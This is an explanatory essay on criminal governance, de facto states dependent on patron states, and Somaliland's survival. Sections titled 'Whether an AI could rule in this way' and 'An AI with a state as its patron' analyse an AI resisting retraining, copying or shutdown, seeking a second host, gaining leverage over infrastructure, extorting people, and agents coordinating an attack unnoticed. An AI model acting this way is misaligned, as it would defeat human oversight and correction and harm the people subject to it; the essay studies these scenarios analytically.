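The political scientist Benjamin Lessing calls rule by gangs "criminal governance", which he defines as "the imposition of rules or restrictions on behavior by a criminal organization". The rules can apply to the group's own members, to other criminals or to ordinary residents. Lessing excludes pure extortion, where the only rule is to pay.

An article in LASA Forum, the magazine of the Latin American Studies Association, describes neighbourhoods where residents vote, pay their electricity bills and use public clinics. The police can usually enter when they like but seldom stay long, and residents say the local gang is in charge. Its rules may include curfews, taxes and punishments, and some gangs also interfere in elections, according to LASA Forum's *Varieties of Criminal Governance in Latin American Democracies*. Residents can also benefit. The Wire's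 *When Criminals Rule the Land* reports that in Rocinha, a large favela in Rio de Janeiro, gangs settle property disputes between neighbours and provide some public services, and that people there say they feel safe.

*Criminal Governance in Latin America* (Uribe, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) estimates how common criminal governance is, using a 2020 survey of 1,000 to 1,200 people in each of 18 countries. The survey asked whether criminal groups were present where respondents lived and, if so, what those groups did. Fourteen percent said that the groups kept order or reduced crime, which corresponds to 77 to 101 million people, or 67 to 90 million after the researchers reweighted the samples to match census data.

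These people live with criminal governance, but they do not necessarily have to obey a gang themselves. Someone might report, for example, that a gang bans robbery around its drug corner. The survey question also referred to the respondent's "municipality or neighborhood", so some people may have answered for a whole city. On the other hand, gangs may have kept interviewers out of the areas they controlled most tightly, and some people will have been afraid to answer. A more precise survey in Colombia in 2023 gave a figure of 15 percent, compared with 9 percent for Colombia in the 2020 data. In the 2023 survey, 14 percent said they had to submit to a criminal group's rules. The regional estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

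Uribe and colleagues found that, contrary to what one might expect, the state appeared stronger in places where gangs governed than in places where gangs were present but did not govern. Residents of the governed places had more confidence in the government and were less likely to call the police corrupt. These places also scored higher on measures such as the number of schools, hospitals and police stations per person. This pattern has several possible explanations. Economic growth could attract both officials and gangs, governments might send more staff to places where gangs rule, or gangs might govern because the state is near.

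In *Gang rule*, Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2024) found evidence for the last of these in Medellín, Colombia. Leaders from 30 criminal groups told them in interviews that they governed to protect their drug income from the police. A robbery or street fight brings police into the neighbourhood, where they may seize drugs and arrest dealers. A gang that prevents robberies and settles fights gives residents less reason to call the police, and residents who feel grateful to the gang or dependent on it are less likely to inform on it.

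The researchers then ran an experiment with the city government in 80 neighbourhood units (J-PAL, *Contesting Criminal Gang Governance in Medellin*). In half of them, the city greatly increased the presence of its civilian staff for two years and offered more help with services and disputes. Blattman and colleagues saw no decrease in gang rule. This result is weak evidence on its own, because the city may have done too little or failed to keep its promises, and it did struggle to deliver in the areas where the state had been weakest.

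A longer test began in 1987, when Medellín redrew its internal districts and left neighbouring blocks with different access to government services and security for the next three decades. Blattman and colleagues found that gangs governed more on the blocks with better access, mainly where there was the most drug money to protect. This fits what the gang leaders had said. It may not apply to gangs with no drug market to defend. In Montevideo, Uruguay, welfare and policing seem to have kept gangs from governing much beyond the drug trade.

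### Mafias and prison gangs

Some criminal organizations govern people without holding a district. Diego Gambetta argued in *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993) that a mafia is best understood as a business that sells protection. He quotes a cattle breeder who expects the butcher to cheat him and knows that the butcher expects the same of him. Both pay a third man a percentage to guarantee the deal. The guarantee works because both believe the third man will punish whoever cheats.

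On this view, the mafia's main asset is a reputation for violence, so it doesn't have to use violence often. Its customers may get a real service, but they can't easily refuse it or complain about the price. The business also depends on distrust. If butchers and breeders came to trust each other, or could rely on a court, they would stop paying, so a mafioso benefits from keeping some deals unsafe.

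David Skarbek applied similar reasoning to California's prisons in *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014). When the prisons were small, inmates followed an informal code and knew one another's reputations. As the population grew, too many strangers arrived for this to work. Inmates still traded drugs and lent money, but they could not take a debtor to court. Gangs took over enforcement by making each group responsible for its members. If a man doesn't pay his debt, his own gang pays it or punishes him, because it wants others to keep dealing with its members.

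Prison gangs can have power outside prison because criminals expect to end up inside. A street dealer in Los Angeles might be safe for years if he refused to pay the Mexican Mafia, a prison gang, but once the police arrested him, he would be living among its members. He pays to avoid being beaten in prison.

Inmates founded Brazil's Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC) in a São Paulo state prison in 1993, and it came to dominate most of the state's prisons. Its leaders used smuggled mobile phones to give orders to members outside. The PCC bans unauthorized killings in the poor outskirts of São Paulo, and imprisoned members hear disputes by phone and decide on punishments. Anyone in the drug trade there has to assume that he will be under the PCC's control if he goes to prison.

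São Paulo was once Brazil's murder capital and is now one of its safest cities. Uribe and colleagues credit the PCC with part of the change, though researchers disagree about how much was due to better policing, gun control and an ageing population. The government has also unintentionally helped the PCC, because each wave of arrests sends a prison gang more recruits and more people who need its protection. LASA Forum lists mass imprisonment among the conditions that allowed such gangs to form in Latin America.

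### Whether an AI could rule in this way

An AI system could most easily enforce rules by granting or withholding a service. Online marketplaces already make sellers comply without police, by closing the accounts of those who break the rules. An AI that ran a payment system or a benefits office could put similar pressure on many more people. It could also act as Gambetta's guarantor by holding a buyer's money until the goods arrived and recording who had cheated.

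Withholding a service only works on people who need it and cannot get it elsewhere. Shoppers shut out of one site can use another, but pensioners cannot switch to another pensions ministry. The PCC, a Brazilian prison gang, has power over drug dealers because they expect to spend time in prisons it controls. An AI would also need to control something people could not avoid, and an AI inside a large organization would be much more likely to do so than one hiding on other people's machines.

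The PCC's leaders are also physically situated much like an AI, since they live in buildings that the state owns and guards and rule by sending messages. But their messages matter because thousands of members will act on them, and an AI would have to find such people. The NDC-R had one fighter or administrator for about every sixteen adults it taxed. Software could replace some of the administrators, especially where people leave digital records of what they earn and buy, but it could not search gold miners or guard markets.

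An AI would also lack local knowledge. In 45 percent of the periods that Sánchez de la Sierra studied in Congo, armed groups kept the traditional chiefs in place and governed through them. A chief knows who owns which field and which family will cause trouble. An AI would have even more reason to rely on such people, and they could mislead it, keep part of the money or gradually take over. It would also start as an outsider, like the armed groups that few Congolese households accepted. An AI inside a ministry could avoid much of this difficulty, because its decisions would carry the state's name and people might obey them without knowing that an AI had made them.

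It is less clear that an AI would want to govern anyone. A system running on unauthorized machines might lose them any day, so it would have the short time horizon of a roving bandit. Stolen computing power also resembles a lootable mineral, because the system could use it without anyone's cooperation. Both conditions make plunder more likely than government. An AI that depended on a prosperous city for its hardware and budget, and expected to stay, would have more reason to protect that city. Even then, Cowen's objection is stronger for an AI, because we can't assume it would value what its subjects produce.

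Congo's experience also suggests that a government takes a risk if it tries to weaken such a system without being able to remove it. When soldiers cut off the rebels' regular income but left them armed and nearby, the rebels robbed the villages they had once protected. An AI that planned ahead and lost a steady income might likewise turn to theft or extortion while it still had machines to run on and people to act for it.

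## Dependence on a patron state

A militia can support itself by taxing people, but the government of a small territory seldom raises enough to pay for an army that could hold off its parent state. Nearly all de facto states therefore rely on a patron state, usually a neighbour. Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Transnistria rely on Russia, and Northern Cyprus relies on Turkey.

### What patron and client exchange

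Protection is usually the most important thing a patron provides. It may station troops, arm and train local forces, or make clear that an attack would mean war with a stronger country. It may also cover part of the budget, supply cheap fuel, and open its banks, airports and telephone networks to people who are shut out of other countries' systems. In return, the patron gains influence over the client's decisions and often a military position next to a rival.

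A patron state's passports can serve both the patron and the residents who receive them. About 220,000 people in Transnistria hold Russian citizenship, according to *Alegeri prezidenţiale în regiunea transtreană* (Savitchi, 2026). In May 2026 Vladimir Putin exempted adult applicants there from the usual residence requirement and from tests in Russian language, history and law. More than 60,000 people applied over the summer. A Russian passport lets its holder live and work in Russia. Russia, in turn, gains citizens abroad whom it can claim to defend, as it did when it went to war with Georgia in 2008.

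Caspersen and Gueudet (2024), in *‘No longer what you used to be’*, take four features of the relationship from research on great powers and small states:

- reciprocity: each side supplies something the other wants
- asymmetry: the patron could manage without the client far more easily than the client could manage without the patron
- compliance: the client gives up some freedom of action because it expects benefits, without the patron having to force it
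- affectivity: a sense of loyalty, often based on shared ethnicity, makes the unequal arrangement acceptable

The third feature is the hardest to observe. A government that expects to lose its only protector if it refuses an order has limited freedom to choose, even if nobody has threatened it. But clients have a reason to limit their compliance, because foreign governments already suspect them of being puppets. Affectivity can constrain the patron as well, since voters may punish leaders who abandon people they regard as their own.

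### What clients do when a patron fails them

Caspersen and Gueudet distinguish three kinds of crisis. In the worst, the patron abandons the client. The Serb republic in Croatia collapsed in 1995, and some scholars consider the loss of Serbia's support a main cause. More often, a patron reduces its support. A patron may also force the client to moderate its position, for instance by accepting a peace settlement that rules out independence.

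A client state can respond to its patron in three ways. It can look for another patron, or pretend to. It can try to influence the patron's politicians, officers and voters. Or it can make its obedience harder to enforce. Caspersen and Gueudet studied two clients that tried these responses.

Republika Srpska, the Serb entity in Bosnia, depended on Serbia. In 1995 the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević, negotiated the Dayton peace agreement, largely bypassing the Bosnian Serbs, and the agreement returned them to a Bosnian state. Their foreign minister tried to develop offices in Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States, but ran so short of money that he asked local companies to pay. Russia did not agree to open an office in the entity until 2022.

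Obstruction worked better for a time. The agreement transferred Serb-held parts of Sarajevo to the other Bosnian entity. Radovan Karadžić's party controlled the local councils, police stations and media, so it could spread alarming reports and organize the departure of the Serb residents. But when Karadžić later challenged Milošević publicly, international officials demanded his dismissal, and he lost his post after a meeting in Belgrade.

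Nagorno-Karabakh, the other client, had received about 60 percent of its budget from Armenia. In the 2020 war it lost more than two-thirds of its territory, and Armenia had to withdraw its troops. About 2,000 Russian peacekeepers took over protecting Karabakh. Its leaders courted Russia, even making Russian an official language. Russia gained control over who could enter the enclave, but its peacekeepers did not intervene when Azerbaijan retook it in 2023.

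Karabakh's leaders also appealed to Armenians at home and abroad. In 1998 they helped bring down an Armenian president who was considering a settlement they rejected. In 2022, when Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan hinted at concessions, they protested publicly and held a mass rally. They obtained assurances, but Pashinyan also reminded Karabakh's members of parliament that Armenia paid their salaries. A year later he said Armenia was ready to recognize the enclave as part of Azerbaijan.

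Caspersen and Gueudet conclude that Karabakh's relationship with Armenia and Republika Srpska's with Serbia both became less hierarchical. For Karabakh this was a doubtful gain, because Armenia lost influence largely by failing to protect the enclave. Republika Srpska did better, mainly because Serbia grew weaker and international aid gave it another source of money. By then it was a lawful part of Bosnia, so donors could help it without supporting secession. Donors to a de facto state don't have that assurance, which is why Caspersen and Gueudet write that its patron still has an effective monopoly.

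### Transnistria's unpaid gas

Until 2025 Russia supported Transnistria mainly by not collecting a debt. The money reached the local budget in several steps:

1. Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, delivered gas under a contract with Moldovagaz, a Moldovan company in which Gazprom owns the majority.
2. Transnistria used the gas without paying for it. Gazprom charged the cost to Moldovagaz as debt but did not seriously try to collect it.
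3. The Transnistrian authorities sold the gas to households and businesses and kept the money.
4. The region's main power station burned some of the gas and sold electricity to the rest of Moldova.
5. Steel and cement works used the cheap energy to make goods for export, which brought in wages and taxes.

Observatorul's *Cine ține cu adevărat robinetul gazului?* gives estimates of the accumulated debt ranging from about $9 billion to $11 billion. The economist Ion Preașcă told Timpul, in *Sfârșitul erei gazului ieftin*, that electricity sales alone had brought in up to $150 million a year. The political scientist Vitaly Andrievsky, quoted in Fakti, calls gas and electricity the administration's two main sources of revenue.

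Moldova also had an interest in keeping the arrangement. From December 2022 it bought its own gas on the European market and let Transnistria have everything Gazprom sent, about 5.7 million cubic metres a day. In exchange, Moldova got more than 80 percent of its electricity from the Transnistrian power station.

At the end of 2024 Ukraine refused to renew the contract that let Russian gas cross its territory. Observatorul writes that Gazprom could have sent the gas through the Balkans instead but declined. Russian accounts blame Ukraine, and also Moldova for refusing to pay a disputed debt. Transnistria had no control over these decisions. Its gas supply stopped on 1 January 2025, and for a month factories stood idle while homes lost heating and electricity.

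The European Union and Moldova then offered €60 million in aid if Transnistria raised its energy tariffs and respected human rights. Its leaders refused and accepted a Russian scheme instead. They had an alternative to Russian aid, but it would have left them dependent on Moldova, their parent state. European Pravda's *ЗМІ: у Придністров’ї знову назріває газова криза* (2025) notes that even the Russian scheme needed Moldova's consent, which gave Moldova extra leverage.

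Under the new scheme, the Hungarian company MET buys gas on the European market and Moldovagaz carries it to Transnistria. Russia provides the money through intermediaries, some registered in the United Arab Emirates. Transnistria's leaders have variously called the payments Russian credit and humanitarian aid. Kommersant's *Президентская Молдавская Республика* (2026) cites an estimate by the Polish research centre OSW that deliveries have ranged from 30 to 60 percent of their former level.

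Transnistria's own figures, which Timpul reports in *Exporturile regiunii transnistrene au scăzut cu aproape 60%*, show how much the economy had depended on the old arrangement. In 2025 output fell by almost 18 percent in real terms, industrial production by 27.3 percent and foreign trade by 28.5 percent. Preașcă puts the industrial decline at 15 percent. In the first two months of 2026 industry produced about 1.7 times as much as a year earlier, but this overstates the recovery because there had been no gas in January 2025. Production was still about a fifth below its 2024 level. The estimated average wage in early 2026 was equivalent to about 8,400 Moldovan lei, less than half the 17,400 lei on the other side of the Dniester.

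In May 2026 Transnistria's authorities asked residents and businesses for donations to help pay pensions and public salaries, as Gândul's *Transnistria, în pragul colapsului financiar* reports. By July they had spent about 60 percent of the money, and donors were losing enthusiasm, according to Timpul's *Tiraspolul a prelungit starea de urgență în economie*. The government could no longer meet its ordinary costs without emergency help, though Andrievsky's claim that its budget "no longer exists" goes too far.

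The new supply route has also failed repeatedly. In November 2025 the power station switched to coal and large factories stopped work, reportedly because Russia had paid late. In March 2026 officials again ordered a switch to coal and strict gas saving, blaming events in the Middle East.

In late 2026 Russia was still promising Transnistria support that did not arrive reliably. On 4 November Putin gave Transnistria's leader, Vadim Krasnoselsky, a state honour and called him president, although Russia does not recognize the republic (Frunze, *Vasalul lui Putin de la Tiraspol, decorată de Kremlin*, 2026). Krasnoselsky returned with assurances that Russia would not abandon the region. His economy minister said there was money to buy gas until 1 April, at up to three million cubic metres a day in winter (Frunze, *Krasnoselski îi mulțumește Moscovei pentru ajutorul promis Transnistriei*, 2026).

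The power station was burning coal while they were speaking. PRO TV Chișinău reports in *MGRES a trecut din nou pe cărbune* that gas deliveries fell by about a third between 13 and 20 November, and that the plant went back to coal on the 27th after a short return to gas.

Moldova has gained some of the influence Russia lost. Its regulator decides whether Moldovagaz may supply gas to Transnistria, and in September 2026 its government asked the regulator to extend that permission to the end of April 2027, Interfax-Ukraine reports. Moldova is also phasing out the region's tax exemptions by 2030. But this influence has not yet changed Transnistria's politics. President Krasnoselsky cannot run in the election due on 13 December 2026, and Kommersant considers the favourite to be his deputy prime minister, Vitaly Neagu, who calls Transnistria an outpost of the "Russian world".

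### Abkhazia after Russia recognized it

Abkhazia won its war against Georgia in 1993, but Russia at first favored Georgia and blockaded Abkhazia. Russia gradually became Abkhazia's patron from about 2000 and recognized its independence in August 2008, after the Russo-Georgian war. Few other governments did the same. According to Radio Free Europe's Georgian service (2026), Nicaragua, Venezuela and Syria still recognized Abkhazia in August 2026, while Vanuatu, Tuvalu and Nauru had withdrawn their recognition.

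Recognizing Abkhazia allowed Russia to put its military presence there on a treaty basis. Russian border guards arrived under a 2009 agreement, and a year later Russia formally took over the base at Gudauta, which houses about 4,000 troops. Further treaties in 2014 and 2020 covered defence and aligning Abkhaz law with Russian law.

Russian officers also took senior posts. Anatoly Khrulyov, who had commanded a Russian army in the 2008 war, became chief of Abkhazia's general staff in 2015. According to *Does recognition matter?* (2024), his successor was a serving Russian general who had already been South Ossetia's defence minister.

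In September 2024 Russia suspended payments that topped up the wages of Abkhaz teachers, doctors and other public employees. Russian officials complained that Abkhazia had not kept its promises to change its laws. One of the disputed measures was an agreement giving Russian investors tax and property privileges. Many Abkhaz feared it would let wealthy outsiders buy up a country of fewer than 250,000 people. On 15 November protesters broke into the parliament compound. President Aslan Bzhania resigned four days later, and in December parliament rejected the agreement.

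This was the third reply that Caspersen and Gueudet describe, making obedience harder, though street protesters did it against their own president's wishes. The protests stopped the agreement but did not reduce Abkhazia's dependence. During that winter's severe power shortage, Abkhazia needed emergency electricity from Russia. In March 2025 Badra Gunba, Bzhania's former vice-president and Moscow's preferred candidate, won the presidency.

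Russian aid then rose sharply in 2025, when it supplied 8.38 billion of the 17.09 billion roubles in Abkhazia's central budget, or 49 percent, according to Abkhazia-Inform's *СВЕДЕНИЯ ОБ ИСПОЛНЕНИИ РЕСПУБЛИКАНСКОГО БЮДЖЕТА ЗА 2025 Г* (2026). Sources disagree on how far aid had fallen the year before. Sputnik Abkhazia's *Структура доходов бюджета Абхазии за 2024 и 2025 годы* (2026) gives 3.7 billion roubles for 2024, while Interfax's *Российская финансовая помощь Абхазии в 2025 году выросла почти на 20%* reports that the finance minister told parliament it was 7.06 billion. The lower figure matches the growth in the central budget, so the minister may have counted money that went outside it.

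Aid may fall again. The central budget for 2026 includes only 4.2 billion roubles from Russia, and the Abkhaz government puts the full allocation for the year at 6 billion. Some of the aid under a new five-year agreement can raise the pay of prosecutors and state security guards, which would give them a personal interest in good relations with Moscow.

### Northern Cyprus and Turkey

Turkey has kept troops in Northern Cyprus since it invaded in 1974, and most estimates range from 30,000 to 40,000 troops. It also finances the administration through agreements that the two governments usually negotiate each year. The 2026 agreement provides about 23 billion Turkish lira, including money left over from earlier years. Turkey's vice-president, Cevdet Yılmaz, said that 42 percent would go to defence, 48 percent to infrastructure and the wider economy, and 10 percent to public finances, according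 to Gündem Kıbrıs' *“2026 Yılı İktisadi ve Mali İşbirliği Anlaşması” imzalandı*.

Enikos (2026) reports that the published text lists 20.7 billion lira, or about $453 million, including 9.65 billion for defence. The defence share is 47 percent. The two accounts are consistent if Yılmaz included the leftover money in his total. The European Union has set aside €37.25 million for Turkish Cypriots in 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *Turkish Cypriots allocated €37m in next year’s EU budget* (2026). This is roughly a tenth of the new Turkish money.

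The agreements also shape how Northern Cyprus is run. Halkın Sesi's *Seçimler zamanı geldiğinde yapılacak* reports that its prime minister, Ünal Üstel, said the 2026 agreement contained public administration reforms and called Turkey's presence the only power that kept Turkish Cypriots safe. Turkey also supplies water, seven mobile generating units and fuel for electricity. In July 2026 the two governments signed a memorandum for an undersea gas pipeline about 101 kilometres long, according to Sigmalive (2026). The pipeline should make electricity cheaper, but it would give Turkey another supply it could cut.

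Turkish Cypriots can still vote against Turkey's wishes. In October 2025 Tufan Erhürman won the presidency with about 63 percent of the vote, defeating Ersin Tatar, whom the Turkish government favoured. Erhürman supported a federation with the Greek Cypriots, while Tatar, like Turkey, wanted two separate states on the island. A nationalist ally of Turkey's president responded by urging the Turkish Cypriot parliament to vote to join Turkey.

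Erhürman has since avoided a confrontation. In July 2026 he praised the "harmony" of his cooperation with the Turkish government, according to Cyprus Mail's *Erhurman acclaims ‘harmony’ with Turkey as Cyprus problem efforts continue* (2026). He has promised to consult Turkey during talks on Cyprus, while Yılmaz still insists on the sovereign equality of the two sides. The new president also had little room to change the financial relationship, because Üstel's government remained in office and signed the 2026 agreement.

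Seeking other partners has not reduced the dependence much either. In October 2026 Erhürman told a summit of the Organization of Turkic States that there were "no obstacles" to closer relations with Turkish Cypriots, as Cyprus Mail reports in *Erhurman to Turkic states* (2026). He made even this appeal to other governments in Ankara, the patron's capital. A month later, Turkish Cypriot politicians were calling for action because local banks, despite Turkey's recognition, had lost some of their ability to transfer euros and pounds, according to Cyprus Mail's *Alarm raised after Turkish Cypriot banks’ transfers curtailed* (2026).

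### Whether the patron's recognition frees or binds the client

A patron that recognizes its client has to treat it, at least on paper, as another state, by exchanging ambassadors and signing treaties with it. This might give the client more independence, but it might also tie the client more closely to the patron, because each treaty can bring in more of the patron's troops, officials and laws.

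Scholars disagree about how much independence Abkhazia and South Ossetia have kept from Russia. Alexander Cooley and Lincoln Mitchell argued in 2010 that the two territories had real independence until Russian recognition made them almost part of Russia. Thomas Ambrosio and William Lange replied in 2016 that this underrated the territories' ability to win concessions. The 2014 treaty between Russia and Abkhazia partly supports their reply, because the first plan included a common defence infrastructure under Russian command and the Abkhaz side insisted on removing it.

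*Does recognition matter?* examined whether recognition by a patron matters for the seven de facto states that had one at the end of 2020. Patrons had recognized three of them, Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Northern Cyprus. The study looked at how many of the patron's people held government posts and how far the patron's forces were present in the territory or integrated with local ones. For the three recognized states, it compared 2020 with the situation four years before recognition. In *Gain recognition, lose independence?*, Kemoklidze, Blakkisrud and colleagues (2024) conclude from their research that recognition could bring more security but did not necessarily bring autonomy, and that Russian control increased in Abkhazia and South Ossetia.

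The increase may have had other causes. Russia recognized both territories just after fighting a war over them, and it would probably have sent more troops even without recognizing them. Some of its influence also predated recognition. Kemoklidze and colleagues list three prime ministers of South Ossetia who came from Russia, but the first took office in 2005, three years before recognition.

Transnistria supports the same conclusion. Russia does not recognize it, but has stationed troops there, issued passports to its residents and supplied the gas its economy ran on. How much a client can refuse its patron seems to depend less on whether the patron recognizes it than on who funds it and guards its borders. Recognition mostly makes it easier to put these arrangements in writing.

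### An AI with a state as its patron

A government might shelter an autonomous AI to get its help with research, intelligence or cyber operations. In return, the government could offer computers, electricity and protection from other governments' police. The exchange would be more unequal than in any of these cases.

A state that held an AI's machines and power supply could copy the system, alter the copy to make it more obedient and switch off the original. Russia can stop Transnistria's gas, but it cannot duplicate the territory or rewrite what the people there want. Milošević needed more than two years of pressure to make the Bosnian Serbs comply, whereas an AI's host might try to get the same result by retraining it. The host might promise not to, but the AI could not enforce the promise, just as the subjects of Olson's autocrat could not enforce his.

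These powers would have limits. A copy would start with the same aims as the original, and altering a complex system can damage abilities that the host wants to keep. Owning the machines also does not guarantee that the host understands what the AI is doing. OpenAI owned the computers on which its agents planned the attack on Hugging Face, but failed to notice their coordination for weeks. If a state could reliably change an AI whenever it liked, however, the AI would be under its effective control and no longer autonomous, which would make it more like a puppet than a client.

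Of the three responses open to a client, lobbying looks weakest for an AI. Armenians cared about Karabakh partly because other Armenians lived there, and few voters would feel that kind of kinship with a program. Officials who profited from the AI's work might defend it, but a more obedient copy could serve them just as well.

A second patron would be more useful. An AI has no homeland, so in principle a rival state could host it. If a copy were already running there, the first host could no longer end the system by cutting the power. But the second copy would depend on its own host, which could also alter it, and the two copies might end up serving opposing governments. A first host that suspected this plan would also have a reason to act before the copy was made.

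The remaining option is to make obedience harder to enforce. Karadžić's party could obstruct the handover of Sarajevo because its members ran the councils and police stations. An AI that ran a host state's tax system or power grid would have similar leverage, but only while the state lacked a substitute. A government that could copy the AI would be well placed to build a substitute, and could test it on the same work before switching the original off.

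## Somaliland: survival without a strong patron

Somaliland declared independence from Somalia in May 1991, and in its first decade no foreign state funded its government or promised to defend it. The territory had been a British protectorate until June 1960, when Britain left and 34 UN members recognized it as a state. Five days later it voluntarily united with the former Italian colony to the south. Somaliland's leaders therefore say they ended a union rather than seceded. Other governments wanted to reunify Somalia and ignored this argument.

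The union had gone badly for the Isaaq, the largest clan in the north. In 1981 Isaaq exiles founded the Somali National Movement (SNM) to fight Somalia's dictator, Siad Barre. His forces bombed the northern cities in 1988 and killed an estimated 50,000 people. When his regime fell in January 1991, the SNM was the strongest force in the north. Some of its leaders considered a federation with the south, partly because they expected little foreign help if they seceded, but crowds shouting "No more Mogadishu!" changed their minds.

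### How the clans made peace

The SNM never had much outside support, as Phillips (2016) explains in *When less was more*. The SNM asked each household for at least one sheep a year and one man to fight. Isaaq people working abroad sent money through relatives to financiers in Ethiopia, near the Somali border. The financiers kept control of these funds, so SNM commanders did not come to dominate business the way militia leaders did in the south.

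The SNM's first government nearly failed. In 1992 President Abdirahman Ali Tuur tried to create a national force and disarm the militias, and clans fought over the port of Berbera and its revenue. Elders ended the fighting at a meeting in Sheekh that October and set out principles for a larger conference.

The larger conference met in Borama from January to May 1993. Its 150 official delegates agreed that all militias would stand down and hand their weapons to the government. They also created an elected lower house, an unelected House of Elders (the Guurti), a presidency and independent courts. Nearly two-thirds of the delegates voted to replace Tuur with Mohamed Haji Ibrahim Egal, whose civilian government Barre had overthrown in 1969.

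A commentary on allAfrica claims that local communities and businesspeople paid for the whole Borama conference, with families housing the delegates. This is nearly right, but Phillips (2013), in *Political Settlements and State Formation*, found that foreign donors gave about $100,000 for Borama. They gave almost nothing for the other peace conferences between 1991 and 1997.

The Borama conference did not end the violence either. From late 1994 clans fought over Hargeisa airport and its revenue. The war spread to Burao and lasted until 1996. Another conference then kept Egal in office, but this time his own government paid for it.

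### The merchants' bargain

Egal needed money to turn militiamen into soldiers. He got it from a small group of wealthy merchants, many of them livestock traders, and in return let them make what Phillips calls extraordinary profits. For instance, the merchants who funded a new currency in 1994 made a windfall from it. By 1995 Somaliland had an army of about 5,000, mostly former militiamen.

The merchants gained a say in government because Egal had few other lenders. They mostly used this influence to support peace, since herders and exporters need safe roads, shared wells and open pastures. Eubank (2010) argues in *Peace-Building without External Assistance* that, without foreign aid, small groups that tried to govern alone ran out of support and had to share power with their opponents. The paper also argues that ordinary people had less reason to fear a new dictatorship, because the government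 could not survive without their taxes.

The elections that followed are good evidence for some kind of accountability. When Egal died in 2002, his vice-president, who came from a smaller clan, succeeded him peacefully. A year later the new president won an election by about 80 votes out of nearly half a million, and his opponents did not take up arms. In 2024 the opposition candidate, Abdirahman Mohamed Abdullahi, defeated the sitting president. But that vote came two years late because the Guurti had extended the president's term.

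It is harder to show that the lack of aid produced this result. Eubank worked from existing literature, without interviews or fieldwork, and he accepts that nobody can know how Somaliland would have developed with aid. Tests of his hypothesis elsewhere have produced conflicting results. In *Taxation, foreign aid and political governance* (2014), Asongu used data from 53 African countries between 1996 and 2010 and called the hypothesis "invalid in Africa". In *On Taxation, Political Accountability and Foreign Aid* (2015), Asongu studied the same number of countries over the same period and broadly confirmed it.

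Phillips agrees that isolation helped, but gives a less democratic explanation. Politicians and merchants kept the peace because neither could prosper without the other, and no foreign donor would rescue them if a deal collapsed. Somalia's leaders, by contrast, could turn to foreign governments and organizations, which sponsored at least 17 sets of peace talks for them. One conference in Nairobi lasted more than two years, until the Kenyan authorities held a farewell party to get the delegates to leave. According to a 2012 report, Somalia's government still got about 70 percent of its budget from abroad.

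Phillips also stresses fear. No government in Hargeisa has ever had a monopoly on force, and the wars of the 1990s convinced the clans that none of them could dominate the rest. In *When There Was No Aid* (2020), she argues that even institutions too weak to guarantee security can help prolong peace. People who think war could easily return will tolerate a lot to avoid it, including a few families' control of the economy. *Somaliland's authoritarian turn* is more critical, arguing that the business interests that brought stability also limited democracy.

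Eubank and Phillips therefore differ over whom the government had to satisfy. Phillips's answer fits Egal's presidency better, because a few lenders had more power over him than voters did, and Somaliland held no direct presidential election until 2003.

### Money from abroad and a weak parent state

Somaliland was less self-reliant than its lack of a strong patron suggests. Eubank cites estimates of $30 million to $43 million in aid in 2002 and about $79 million a year by 2009. The government's budget ranged from $20 million to $40 million between 1999 and 2007, so aid was sometimes larger than the budget. But aid agencies and local organizations spent this money, not the government, and perhaps less than half of it reached the ground. Emigrants sent home about $200 million a year, more than Somaliland earned from exports. These figures support a narrower version of Eubank's argument, that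 rulers had little foreign money they could spend, even though their people received a good deal.

A stronger objection is that good government cannot explain why nobody reconquered Somaliland. The settlement kept Somaliland's clans from destroying it, but it was safe from outside attack because Somalia was weak. Somalia's central government had collapsed, and its successors have struggled to control their own capital. Nagorno-Karabakh also had elections and working institutions, but its parent state, Azerbaijan, could afford a modern army and retook it.

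### Berbera and the Ethiopian memorandum

Berbera, on the Gulf of Aden, is Somaliland's main port and its best source of customs revenue. In 2016 the government gave DP World, a ports company owned by Dubai, a 30-year concession with up to $442 million of planned investment. Somalia's parliament banned the company in 2018, but work continued. Berbera can now handle the equivalent of 500,000 standard containers a year, and a 250-kilometre road corridor links it to Ethiopia, according to Mereja Media's *Somaliland Berbera port*.

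Ethiopia has no coast and sends most of its trade through Djibouti. On 1 January 2024 its prime minister signed a memorandum with Somaliland on leasing about 20 kilometres of coastline for 50 years, partly for a naval base. Somaliland's leaders announced that Ethiopia would recognize Somaliland in return, but Ethiopia said only that it would assess the question.

Somalia declared the memorandum void and signed defence agreements with Turkey and Egypt, which has its own dispute with Ethiopia over the Nile. That December Turkey brokered a declaration in which Ethiopia agreed to seek access to the sea under Somalia's sovereignty. Ethiopia did not formally cancel the memorandum, but it got no base, and Somaliland was not recognised. Somalia was still too weak to take Hargeisa, but it could now find allies who made it harder for other states to recognise Somaliland.

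### The loss of Las Anod

Somaliland's largest territorial loss was to people it claimed as citizens. It had held Las Anod, the main town of the eastern region of Sool, since 2007, but Puntland also claims the region. Most of the town's residents belong to the Dhulbahante clan, and many of them never accepted separation from Somalia.

After gunmen killed a local politician in Las Anod in December 2022, security forces shot at protesters. Somaliland then withdrew its troops from the town. In February 2023 Dhulbahante elders declared that they wanted to be part of Somalia. Somaliland's army shelled Las Anod for months, but in August clan fighters overran its main base nearby and drove it west. Somalia later accepted the area's new administration as one of its federal states.

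The defeat supports the view that Somaliland depends on consent, because its army could not hold a town whose clan elders had rejected it. Consent is also under strain in the west, where a dispute over a cultural gathering in December 2025 led to violence in Borama, the town that hosted the 1993 conference. Civilians were reportedly killed. allAfrica's *Listening At Home Before Looking Abroad* (2026) links the unrest to complaints in both regions about political influence and development money.

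### Recognition by Israel

On 26 December 2025 Israel became the first UN member to recognize Somaliland since 1991. President Abdullahi visited Israel in June 2026 and opened an embassy in Jerusalem, where only seven other countries had one, as Africanews reports in *Somaliland opens embassy in Jerusalem after historic Israeli recognition* (2026). Israel's ambassador presented his credentials in Hargeisa on 1 November.

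Somalia called Israel's recognition of Somaliland a "naked invasion", according to The Rio Times' *Somali Leader Calls Israel, Taiwan Threats* (2026). Its president has since accused Israel of wanting a naval base. Somaliland officials have said they are open to an Israeli base, but Abdullahi denies that talks have taken place, as Africanews reports in *Israel's first ambassador presents credentials in Somaliland* (2026).

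The African Union also condemned Israel's decision, because it fears that recognizing Somaliland would encourage breakaway movements elsewhere. Somaliland's government replies that its borders are the ones it had at independence in 1960, so they comply with the union's rule that African states keep the borders they inherited. Somaliland's president put the case for independence to the African Union in 2005, without success.

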